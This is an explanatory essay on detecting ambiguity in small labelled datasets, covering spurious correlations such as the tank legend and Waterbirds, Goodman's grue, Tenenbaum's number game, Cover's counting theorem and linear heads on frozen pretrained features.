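# Using pretrained models to list what a small labelled set might mean

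## What a small labelled set leaves open

In supervised learning, a person supplies labelled examples and a program searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. When there are few examples, several quite different rules usually reproduce the labels equally well, and an ordinary program returns one without indicating that the others exist. One proposed remedy is to use a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a large and general body of data, to list the alternatives, so that someone can ask the person who supplied the labels which rule they meant. It is unclear whether this makes ambiguity feasible to detect, or whether the list can only include concepts the pretrained model already has.

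The usual illustration is a story about tanks that is probably not true. As Fraser (1998) tells it, a research team took 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees alone, trained a neural network on half of each, and found that it sorted the other half correctly. On a new batch of photographs from the Pentagon, it did no better than chance. Someone then noticed that the team had photographed all the tanks under cloud and all the empty woods in sunshine, so the colour of the sky had been enough to tell them apart. Fraser concedes that the story may be apocryphal, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions dating back to 1992, makes a good case that it is. The tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others, and sometimes the giveaway is instead the angle of the shadows or two rolls of film developed differently. The story most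 likely grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s.

The essay recommends real cases instead, such as this one from medicine. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a chest X-ray collection in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and it will then do worse on untreated patients, who matter most.

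Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, recreated the tank legend in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, to tell the two groups apart. It separated the training pictures perfectly. They then ran it on unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks went together less closely, and it no longer separated tanks from forests. In a random sample of 30, the "tank" side of the ranking held more of the pictures without a tank. Unlike in the legend, their algorithm also produced a second hypothesis about what the labels meant, together with a classifier for it. To find out what the second hypothesis was, they looked for the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. The two most extreme pictures showed that one classifier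 was tracking brightness and the other tanks.

The post does not explain how the algorithm found the second hypothesis. A reader asked for technical details in the comments and was promised a paper. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) later described the company's method, ACE, as proprietary. The demonstration is one success on a case whose answer the builders already knew. The post supports it with sorted pictures and gives no accuracy figures.

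### Noticing a second idea

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the tank story to set a task for a machine, which is to "notice when there's more than one plausible idea that describes the boundary". A human looking at the labelled photographs might think of several things the labels could mean (tanks, sunny weather, bright pictures) and ask which one was intended. The research agenda that Taylor (2016) and co-authors wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists "inductive ambiguity identification" first among its eight topics. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a written-up talk, describes the problem in terms of ambiguous test examples, and slides from MIRI show a cat classifier that answers "ambiguous" instead of guessing. The two descriptions are compatible, because a test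 picture is ambiguous when the plausible ideas would label it differently.

This resembles active learning, in which a program selects unlabelled inputs for a person to label, typically those its current rule is least certain about. Arbital explains why it may be a different problem. Suppose the program has learned brightness first, because brightness is simple. Its uncertain cases are then pictures of middling brightness, and it may well show the user random fields of pixels in that range. The user, who doesn't know what is going on, answers "not a tank" each time. These answers are correct, but the program learns from them that only very bright pictures count as tanks, which refines the wrong rule. A dark photograph of a tank would have exposed the mistake, but the brightness rule classifies dark photographs with confidence, so they are not among the uncertain cases the program selects.

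When a pretrained model has a good enough representation, the borderline cases of one idea often include the cases on which two ideas conflict. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) considers a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles, which leaves the correct label for a blue square undefined. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they queried the cases they were uncertain about, while models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The gains came from queries that happened to separate the possible tasks, such as objects on atypical backgrounds. The user still gets only a better classifier and a series of requests for labels, without being told that their examples had two meanings or what the second one was.

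### Definitions

A concept here is a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible input, or formally a function *c* from the set *X* of inputs to {0, 1}. The labelled set consists of *n* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), and a concept is consistent with it if *c*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every pair. Because people mislabel things, it often makes sense to accept any concept that mismatches at most a small fraction ε of the labels. The intended concept is the rule that the person who supplied the labels had in mind, and a candidate concept is any consistent rule that might be the intended one. Concept ambiguity occurs when two or more plausible candidates differ on inputs that matter outside the labelled set.

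If only brightness and the presence of a tank matter in Aligned AI's pictures, there are four possible kinds of picture. The labels fix the answer for two kinds and leave the other two open, so 2² = 4 rules are consistent with the labels.

| Kind of picture | Label | "Tank" | "Bright" | "Tank and bright" | "Tank or bright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, tank | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
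| Dark, no tank | no | no | no | no | no |
| Dark, tank | none given | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bright, no tank | none given | no | yes | no | yes |

The restriction to plausible rules matters. Hardly anyone would assemble photographs to convey "tank or bright", though "tank and bright" is just about imaginable for a camera that works only by day. If any rule is allowed, every unseen picture could be labelled either way, so a method needs a limited stock of concepts before it can list possible meanings.

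Whether a labelled set is ambiguous also depends on which inputs matter. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows a handwritten zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also distinguish the classes, so there are really hundreds of features. He says the unlabelled images determine which of them deserve separate treatment. If those images include zeros above ones, the top and bottom digits need to be treated separately, and if they include digits with their halves swapped, other features do. Lee and colleagues use the same idea in a definition. They take an unlabelled set *D* from the setting where the classifier will be used, and treat two rules *f* and *g* as the same if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for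 every *x* in *D*. Under this definition, a labelled set can be ambiguous for one use but not for another.

Three tasks are easily confused: listing the candidates, judging whether the labels are ambiguous, and finding out which candidate the person meant. Lee and colleagues separate the first from the third. In their example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. The program first trains classifiers that all fit the labels but give different answers on unlabelled pictures. A single label for a cow in a desert then decides between "animal" and "background". Their method mostly leaves out the judgement about ambiguity, because they designed it for data already known or suspected to be underspecified, and the user sets the number of classifiers in advance. In ordinary use, somebody has to make that judgement. The labels don't contain the information needed to choose between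 candidates, so the program has to ask a person, who will soon lose patience if it raises every conceivable alternative.

### Looking for candidates in a pretrained model

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the weights, which are numbers used in that arithmetic. Pretraining sets the weights using broad data, before anyone chooses a particular task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the name "foundation model" for pretrained networks that people can adapt to many tasks, and CLIP is one of its examples. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures so that each picture and its caption are close in a shared space. The position of a picture *x* in that space is its embedding φ(*x*), a vector of several hundred numbers.

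A researcher who leaves the weights unchanged is working with frozen features. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) sets out the standard recipe: compute φ(*x*) once for every labelled picture, store it with its label, and train a linear classifier on the stored vectors. This small classifier is a linear head, also known as a linear probe. For a yes-or-no concept it consists of a vector *w* and a number *b*, and it answers yes when *w* · φ(*x*) + *b* > 0. Geometrically it is a flat cut through the space of embeddings. Two different cuts can both leave all the labelled pictures on their correct sides and still divide the remaining pictures differently, so each is a possible candidate. (Aligned AI's tank classifier was not of this type, because fine-tuning alters the weights of the network itself.)

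Pretrained models are a reasonable place to look for candidate meanings. An untrained network can hardly learn what a tank is from a few dozen photographs, but it can compute brightness directly from the pixels, so it is likely to miss the candidate that a person would name first. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, linear classifiers on the best version of the model matched or exceeded the top score, within statistical error, on 21 of 27 datasets. The datasets included food, cars, textures and flowers, so a linear boundary in the model's features is evidently enough to pick out many human categories. Tamkin and colleagues found that the attributes that disambiguated their tasks were far easier to separate linearly in pretrained models than in models without pretraining.

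However, a head can be accurate without having learned the right concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that heads trained to detect a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary to it. The tank problem therefore also applies to heads trained on a pretrained model. Training one head on the labels gives only one candidate for what they mean, and the head's accuracy on similar pictures doesn't show which candidate it is.

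Researchers have tried three ways of getting more than one candidate. They can fit several heads to the same labels and treat each as a candidate. They can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and look for features that match the labels. Or they can use a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text, to propose descriptions in words and check which ones fit. These methods overlap in places. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes explicit that in CLIP the text embedding of a phrase like "a photo of a cat" can serve as the vector *w*, so a description in words can be used directly as a head.

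### Waterbirds, and how complete a correlation is

Much of the experimental work uses one dataset, Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, so about 240 of the 4,795 pictures break the pattern, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type appears equally often on both backgrounds. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A standard network scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in training, and 60.0% on its worst group.

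Bird and background are only partly correlated in this dataset. The rule "water in the background means waterbird" gets 5% of the training labels wrong, so it is not consistent at zero tolerance, and the bird fits the labels better than the background does. Lee and colleagues made a harder version, Waterbirds-CC, by deleting every training picture in which bird and background do not match. The correlation is then complete, so both rules fit every label and no training method can distinguish them using the labelled set alone.

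Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same kind of network on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched 50%, 95% and 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8% and then to 38.4%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. But when the test birds were shown on plain grey, the network trained under complete correlation reached 94%, close to the 94.7% of the network trained on balanced data. It could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to list candidates, since the network could still detect the concept it had neglected. However, the network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes many species of bird, so the experiment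 is weak evidence about concepts that pretraining didn't cover.

A correlation that thousands of examples would show to be partial can appear complete in a small labelled set. If someone draws ten pictures at random from a source where 95% match, the chance that all ten match is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty pictures, it is about 36%.

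## Why listing candidates requires a prior stock of concepts

Collecting more labels makes a chance correlation less likely to fit them all, but labels alone never determine the answer for an unlabelled input. Suppose a person has labelled *n* of *N* possible inputs yes or no. A rule that fits must match the labels on those *n* inputs but can assign either answer to each of the others, so 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ rules fit. For any unlabelled input, each fitting rule that assigns yes can be paired with one that assigns no and is otherwise identical, so exactly half of the fitting rules assign yes.

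Suppose a person labels 2, 8, 16 and 64 "yes" among the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Then 2⁹⁶ rules, or about 8 × 10²⁸, fit the labels. Half of them include 32 and half exclude it, and the same is true of 33. More labels reduce the number of rules, but half of the remaining rules still include any given unlabelled number. Once 99 of the numbers have labels, two rules remain, and only one of them includes the last number. Tolerating a few mislabelled examples makes no difference, because each rule that includes an unlabelled number has a counterpart that differs only in excluding it, and the two fit the labels equally well.

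Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a program needs a bias to generalise. If it can represent every possible rule and discards only those that contradict the examples, it has merely stored the examples and has no grounds for any answer about a new input. Mitchell defined a bias, in the wording that Gordon and desJardins quote, as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". The table of four rules for the tank pictures relied on a bias, since it included only rules about brightness and the presence of a tank.

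### Grue

Nelson Goodman raised another form of this problem in 1955, when he asked why observing green emeralds supports the claim that all emeralds are green. He defined a rival predicate, "grue", which applies to a thing if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two claims predict different colours for the first emerald examined after *t*.

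The mention of a time in grue's definition doesn't show that the predicate is contrived, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains. Let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before *t* and blue, or not so examined and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define green as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", so for them green would be the predicate that mentions a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of grammar or meaning favours ours. Preferring the simpler hypothesis doesn't help either. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains Goodman's answer that what counts as simple depends on the language.

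Goodman's own solution depends on how people have used predicates in the past. They have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. If both have supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to check, and neither overrides the other, Goodman classes them as nonprojectible, meaning that the evidence doesn't justify either prediction. This is close to a definition of concept ambiguity. "Tank" and "bright" are both ordinary words with long histories, so entrenchment would eliminate the bizarre rules that fit the tank pictures but would not decide between these two.

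A serious objection is that entrenchment comes too late to explain the preference. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traced the preference to an innate sense of natural kinds. He held that people find some things more alike than others before they have any words, and could not form habits without doing so. He suggested that natural selection had made this sense of similarity roughly match the world. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, raises a second objection, that facts about which predicates are entrenched are no easier to find than facts about which classes matter in nature. Everyone who has used the word "green" did so before *t*, so their usage would look the same if they had meant grue.

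A pretrained model has something loosely resembling each of these answers. Training on captions exposes it to a vast record of the words people apply to pictures, which is a kind of entrenchment, and its embeddings place some inputs closer together than others, which is a kind of spacing. But the spacing comes from whatever reduced errors during training, and it need not match the human one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's question to features in deep networks that researchers describe as incomprehensible to humans. These features help explain why tiny changes to a picture can change a network's answer. A network's stock may therefore contain concepts that no person would have meant, unless the world leads different learners to the same concepts, as the natural abstractions hypothesis proposes.

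Checking candidates against a labelled set can only remove them, so something other than the labels has to supply the plausible concepts. The rule "tank if photographed before today, no tank if photographed later" fits every picture Aligned AI collected, and so do endless variations on it. A list that included them all would be correct but useless. Banning rules that mention dates would remove only some of these rules, since "tank or bright" mentions no date. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) likewise says that solving the case of grue does not solve the riddle.

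### How people narrow down a concept

People do manage to learn concepts from a handful of examples, and psychologists have a detailed account of how. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, describes a learner with three ingredients. The hypothesis space *H* is the set of concepts that the learner considers at all. The prior *p*(*h*) is the weight the learner gives each concept *h* before seeing any examples. The likelihood *p*(*X* | *h*) is the probability of seeing the examples *X* if *h* is the right concept. Bayes' rule combines them:

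*p*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *p*(*X* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

To decide whether a new item belongs, the learner adds up *p*(*h* | *X*) over all the concepts that include the item.

The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. Tenenbaum assumes that each one is an independent random draw from the members of the concept. If *h* has |*h*| members, each member has a 1/|*h*| chance of being drawn, so *n* examples that all belong to *h* have likelihood (1/|*h*|)ⁿ. If any example falls outside *h*, the likelihood is 0. Among concepts that fit all the examples, smaller ones therefore have higher likelihoods than larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. This is called the size principle.

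Tenenbaum tested the idea with a number game. The learner sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that satisfy some hidden concept and guesses which others do. Several concepts fit the examples 2, 8, 16 and 64.

| Concept | Members | Likelihood of 16 alone | Likelihood of 2, 8, 16, 64 | Compared with powers of two, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/1,296 | 1 |
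| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 1/6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
| Numbers below 80 | 79 | 1/79 | 1/38,950,081 | about 30,000 times lower |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/256 | about 5 times higher |

With 16 alone, powers of two are favoured over even numbers by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. With four examples the ratio is (50/6)⁴, about 4,800 to 1. Someone drawing four even numbers at random would get only powers of two about once in 4,800 attempts, a suspicious coincidence. The 8 to 1 advantage from a single example still leaves the concept uncertain, because 16 is also a square, a multiple of four and a member of 1,360 different runs of consecutive numbers, and the probability is divided among all of these possibilities.

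The eight people in the experiment behaved much as this predicts. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 0 or 1 according to whether it was a power of two. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple arithmetical rule, and ratings fell gradually with distance from them, dropping below a half at roughly 2 or 3 beyond their range. Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version that ignored the size of concepts and checked only whether they fitted the examples accounted for 74%, and it did not reproduce how sharply people narrowed their guesses after several examples. Eight people is a small sample and the model had two adjustable parameters, but the full model also did better in a second experiment, in which people learned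 made-up words from photographs (98%, against 83% without sizes).

The size principle is powerful only when the learner already has a stock of sensible concepts. The set in the last row of the table, which contains only the four examples, fits better than powers of two, and the size principle always favours such a set when it is available. People don't consider this set, and Tenenbaum's model doesn't include it. The model's 5,083 hypotheses are 5,050 runs of consecutive numbers and 33 arithmetical properties, such as odd numbers, primes and multiples of seven. If the learner instead gave equal prior weight to all 2⁹⁶ sets that contain the examples, and then applied the size principle, each of the other 96 numbers would have the same probability of belonging, about 48%. The number 32 would be no more likely than 33.

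Tenenbaum took his stock of concepts from people. He chose the two families of number concepts because earlier studies had found both in people's judgements of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. For the made-up words, he built the hypothesis space by clustering the participants' own similarity judgements. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what a learner can do with human concepts, but not about how a machine could acquire them.

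It also matters how similar the concepts in the stock are to one another. Powers of two have far fewer members than even numbers, so a few examples clearly separate the two concepts. Tenenbaum had earlier studied concepts that are rectangles on a graph, such as healthy ranges of cholesterol and insulin. Any rectangle has countless neighbours of almost the same size, and learners needed around 50 examples to converge on the smallest one that fits. Linear heads seem more like the rectangles than the arithmetical properties, because a linear head makes a flat cut through embedding space, and tilting that cut slightly gives one that is nearly the same.

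### When the examples are not a random sample

The figure of 4,800 to 1 holds only if someone drew the examples at random from the concept. If a person instead picks four numbers for reasons unrelated to the concept and then checks whether each one belongs, the labels would be yes under either hypothesis. Each hypothesis then has a likelihood of 1, and the ratio is 1 to 1 however many examples there are. A teaching demonstration of the number game from the Gureckis Lab lets users switch between these two assumptions, called strong sampling and weak sampling. Someone who gathers photographs first and labels them afterwards is closer to weak sampling, so a program that applied the size principle to those labels would be far too confident.

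Biased sampling can be worse than weak sampling, because it makes the size principle favour the wrong concept. Suppose that half of all photographs of tanks are bright, and that a labelled set contains ten tanks, all photographed in sunshine. If the ten were independent random draws, "bright tank" would have 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the likelihood of "tank". But if one photographer took all ten on one afternoon, the sunshine counts as only one observation, and the ratio should be about 2 to 1. The tank legend describes this sort of collection. A program that treated the photographs as independent would confidently reject "tank", the intended concept.

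Examples can also fail to be random because the person chose them to be helpful. Arbital mentions "Gricean implication" as a possible approach to ambiguity but doesn't develop it. This is what listeners infer by assuming that a speaker is trying to be informative. A cooperative teacher who meant even numbers would not show 2, 8, 16 and 64, so the narrower reading, powers of two, is reasonable even though the examples are hand-picked. However, a program can only draw that inference if it has information that a teacher chose the examples, and the labels don't include this.

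The size of a concept, |*h*|, is harder to measure for pictures than for numbers. There are fifty even numbers up to 100, but nobody can count all the possible pictures of tanks. One substitute for |*h*| is the share of some reference collection that the concept covers, but that share depends on the collection. "Bright" covers much more of a set of holiday photographs than of a set taken at night.

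### Five premises

The argument for using a pretrained model is that it supplies the hypothesis space that the labels cannot, so one can list what the labels might mean by checking which of the model's concepts fit them. For this to work, five things have to be true.

1. A program can search the inventory.
2. The inventory contains the intended concept.
3. Its members are distinct in meaning.
4. A program can rank them by how plausible it is that a person meant them.
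5. The candidates that survive support a judgement about whether the labels are ambiguous.

A program can easily search 5,083 number concepts but not 2⁹⁶ sets. Pretrained inventories also vary in size. A sparse autoencoder has a finite dictionary, there are infinitely many possible linear heads, and a language model that proposes descriptions in words has no fixed list. Even a finite dictionary yields many candidates if combinations of features count. A program can easily test 10,000 features one at a time, but they form about 50 million pairs, such as "tank and bright".

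The number game also shows what happens when the right concept is missing. If we remove "powers of two" from the hypothesis space and show the learner 2, 8, 16 and 64 again, it settles on "even numbers", which has about six times the likelihood of "numbers below 80". Nothing in the calculation reveals that a better concept is missing, because probabilities over a hypothesis space add up to 1 whether or not it contains the right answer. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, identified this as a fundamental difficulty for any learner with a fixed language, since it may be unable even to describe the concept it is supposed to learn. They proposed a framework for extending the language automatically, using several sources of knowledge to recommend additions. Missing concepts can therefore be added, but something has to prompt the learner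 to add them.

Candidates should be distinct because a user will be asked about them. For the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, Tenenbaum's model treats "16 to 23" and "15 to 24" as separate hypotheses, and averaging over many such similar ranges produces its gradual ratings. As questions for a user, though, the two are almost the same, and fifty such ranges could crowd out the one alternative worth raising.

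Ranking the candidates requires a prior, a trustworthy account of how someone chose the examples, or both. Tenenbaum's crude prior gave multiples of eleven the same weight as even numbers, which was good enough for his experiment because the examples largely determined the ranking. When two concepts match the label on every example and cover similar numbers of inputs, their order depends on the prior alone.

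Judging whether labels are ambiguous requires a threshold as well as a list of candidates. If one candidate is favoured by 4,800 to 1, few people would want a program to stop and ask, and at 2 to 1 most would, but the right cut-off depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how patient the user is. Two conflicting candidates are enough to show ambiguity, even if the person meant a third thing that the inventory lacks. But if only one candidate remains, the labels are clear only if the inventory isn't missing another plausible one.

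## Linear heads on frozen features as candidate concepts

The most direct way to get an inventory of concepts out of a pretrained model is to treat every linear head on its frozen features as a concept. Write each label *y*ᵢ as +1 for yes and −1 for no. A head with weight vector *w* is then a candidate if

sign(*w* · φ(*x*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ for every labelled input *x*ᵢ.

The formula omits the constant *b* because every embedding has an extra coordinate equal to 1, whose weight in *w* serves as *b*. Multiplying *w* by any positive number changes none of the answers, so only its direction matters.

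In a toy example, the embedding has two coordinates. The first is +1 if the picture contains a tank and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is +1 if the picture is bright and −1 if it is dark. All the labelled tanks are at (+1, +1) and all the labelled forests are at (−1, −1). The table gives the score *w* · φ(*x*) that each of three heads assigns to each kind of picture.

| Picture | Position | Label | Head (1, 0) | Head (0, 1) | Head (1, 1) |
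|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright tank | (+1, +1) | yes | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Dark forest | (−1, −1) | no | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Dark tank | (+1, −1) | none given | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bright forest | (−1, +1) | none given | −1 | +1 | 0 |

All three heads fit the labels, but their outputs differ on the dark tank picture. The first detects tanks and outputs yes, the second detects brightness and outputs no, and the third weights both features equally and puts the picture exactly on its boundary.

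Many other heads also fit the labels. Any (*w*₁, *w*₂) with *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0 does, which is half of all directions, and exactly half of those classify the dark tank as a tank. Some are strange, such as (2, −1), which fits the labels but gives a dark tank a higher score than a bright one. Putting the constant back adds more rules. For example, (1, 1) with *b* = −1 is "tank and bright", and with *b* = +1 it is "tank or bright".

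The sum of any two heads that fit the labels also fits them, so there is a continuous range of fitting mixtures between "tank" and "bright". A person would name two candidates here, but the inventory includes every mixture in that range.

### How many heads fit

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, from 1965, shows how little a few labels restrict a head in a space of realistic size. Take *n* points in *d* dimensions, and suppose they are in general position, meaning that no *d* or fewer of them are linearly dependent. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the points yes or no. The number of these labellings that some head can reproduce is

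C(*n*, *d*) = 2 × [ C(*n*−1 choose 0) + C(*n*−1 choose 1) + … + C(*n*−1 choose *d*−1) ],

where each term in the brackets is an ordinary binomial coefficient. If *n* ≤ *d*, the brackets contain all the binomial coefficients for *n* − 1, which add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so C(*n*, *d*) = 2ⁿ and heads can reproduce every labelling. There is also a direct argument for this case. When the embeddings are linearly independent, the equations *w* · φ(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ have a solution whatever the labels are.

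The following figures are for embeddings of 768 numbers, a common length.

| Pictures | Share of all labellings that some head reproduces |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 768 | 100% |
| 1,500 | about 82% |
| 1,536 | 50% |
| 1,600 | about 5% |
| 1,700 | about 0.003% |

A linear head can fit any of the 1,048,576 possible labellings of 20 pictures, including labels assigned by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the labels follow a concept. A perfect fit only becomes surprising when there are about twice as many pictures as feature dimensions.

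The 20 labels don't determine the answers for other pictures either. If we add 748 unlabelled pictures, there are 2⁷⁴⁸, or about 10²²⁵, ways to label them, and for each one some linear head produces those labels while still reproducing the original 20. Restricting the learner to linear heads therefore rules out no combination of answers on up to 768 pictures, although the restriction was supposed to provide a bias.

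Adding labels reduces the ambiguity slowly. A new picture remains open if the boundary of some head that fits the labels passes exactly through it, since tilting that head slightly either way changes the answer. Averaged over all the labellings that heads can reproduce, the chance of this is C(*n*, *d*−1) / C(*n*, *d*). With 7,680 labelled pictures, ten for every dimension, it is still about 11%. Labels that follow a real concept may leave fewer new pictures open than this average, but few people who want to convey a concept by example will label thousands of pictures.

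Under the theorem, a head fits if it separates the pictures, however narrowly. Two almost identical pictures can have opposite labels as long as their embeddings are not exactly in line, although the head then needs very large weights. Requiring the labelled pictures to lie some distance from the boundary would exclude such heads. This requirement is sensible, but it is a preference that doesn't come from the labels, and it depends on the distances between pictures in the embedding.

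Frozen features make the candidates easy to describe and search, since each candidate is a list of 768 numbers. To check whether the fitting heads classify a new picture *x* differently, a program can find the largest and smallest values of *w* · φ(*x*) among all *w* that satisfy *y*ᵢ (*w* · φ(*x*ᵢ)) ≥ 1 for every label. This is a linear programme, which can be solved quickly and exactly. With 20 labels and 768 dimensions, though, the test would find differences for practically every picture, so it couldn't direct a user to the few that matter.

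### Which head ordinary training returns

Ordinary training returns a single head from this huge set, and which one it returns depends partly on arbitrary units of measurement. When the labels are separable, logistic regression (the usual way of fitting a head) gradually approaches the maximum-margin head. This is the shortest vector *w* for which *y*ᵢ (*w* · φ(*x*ᵢ)) ≥ 1 on every labelled example. In the two-coordinate example it is (½, ½), which gives the same answers as (1, 1).

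If we multiply the brightness coordinate by five, the tanks move to (+1, +5) and the forests to (−1, −5). The shortest fitting vector becomes (1/26, 5/26). A dark tank, now at (+1, −5), scores (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, which is nearly as far on the "no" side as the labelled forests at −1. The pictures and labels haven't changed, but training now returns something close to a brightness detector.

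Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They measure the variance λ along each direction in which the embeddings vary independently. A head needs less weight in a high-variance direction to have a given effect on the scores, so the preference for short weight vectors favours those directions. They suggest whitening the embeddings first, which means rotating and rescaling them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

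Whitening raised a head's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, without extra labels, on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and negation words are the misleading cue. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on misleading features being the high-variance ones. They also fine-tuned the networks on each dataset before fitting the heads, so these results are not for a model that was only pretrained.

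Whitening also seems to depend on examples where the correlation fails. Their theorem describes an artificial dataset with one intended feature and one misleading feature, each equal to +1 or −1 plus some noise, along with many irrelevant features. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the misleading feature matches the label 90% of the time, the formula gives the intended feature about 46 times the weight of the misleading one, after allowing for their different scales. With a match of 99%, the ratio is about 5, and it approaches 1 as the match approaches 100%. In that limit, whitening can still correct an arbitrary difference in scale, but it leads back to the equal mixture (1, 1), which doesn't choose between the two concepts.

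The maximum-margin head is also an idealisation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained heads for ten times the usual number of steps without reaching it. However, Holstege and colleagues derive the same preference for high-variance directions when training penalises long weight vectors, which is common practice. Training therefore returns one candidate among many, and which one it returns depends partly on the geometry of the embedding, not on what the person meant.

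### Retraining the last layer

If training returns the wrong head, the same features may still support the right one. The best evidence comes from last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and discarded its final linear layer. They then fitted a new head to the network's embeddings of a second, smaller set of pictures, in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. They repeated the fitting on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

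| Training before the new head | Worst-group accuracy, original head | Worst-group accuracy, new head |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without mismatched pictures | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet only | not applicable | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |

The network in the second row was trained only on Waterbirds pictures in which bird and background matched. Its original head did badly on pictures where they didn't match, but its embeddings contained enough information about the bird for a new head to reach almost 90%. The third row is the closest to the proposal to use frozen features, since its network had no training on Waterbirds at all. The last row shows how much these results depended on pretraining. Waterbirds has too few training pictures for a network to learn good bird features from them alone.

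ImageNet features were less useful on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the label is hair colour and the misleading feature is gender. A new head on frozen ImageNet features reached 73.1% accuracy on the worst group, against 88.3% when the network had also trained on the portraits. CelebA is much larger than Waterbirds, and a network trained only on its portraits reached 85.0% with a new head. A general pretrained model is evidently a better source for some concepts than for others.

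Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the background was the intended concept and the bird was the misleading one. When the correlation was complete, so that both tasks had the same training labels, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% for backgrounds, close to the 38.4% for birds. On a mismatched picture, an answer that is wrong for the bird is right for the background, so a network that detected only the background would have scored close to 0% on the bird test and close to 100% on the background test. The networks instead used a mixture of both features, like the head (1, 1).

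Another of their measurements supports the two-coordinate description. The network's score for a complete image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird on plain grey and for the background alone. The network processed bird and background almost separately, and its last layer added the results.

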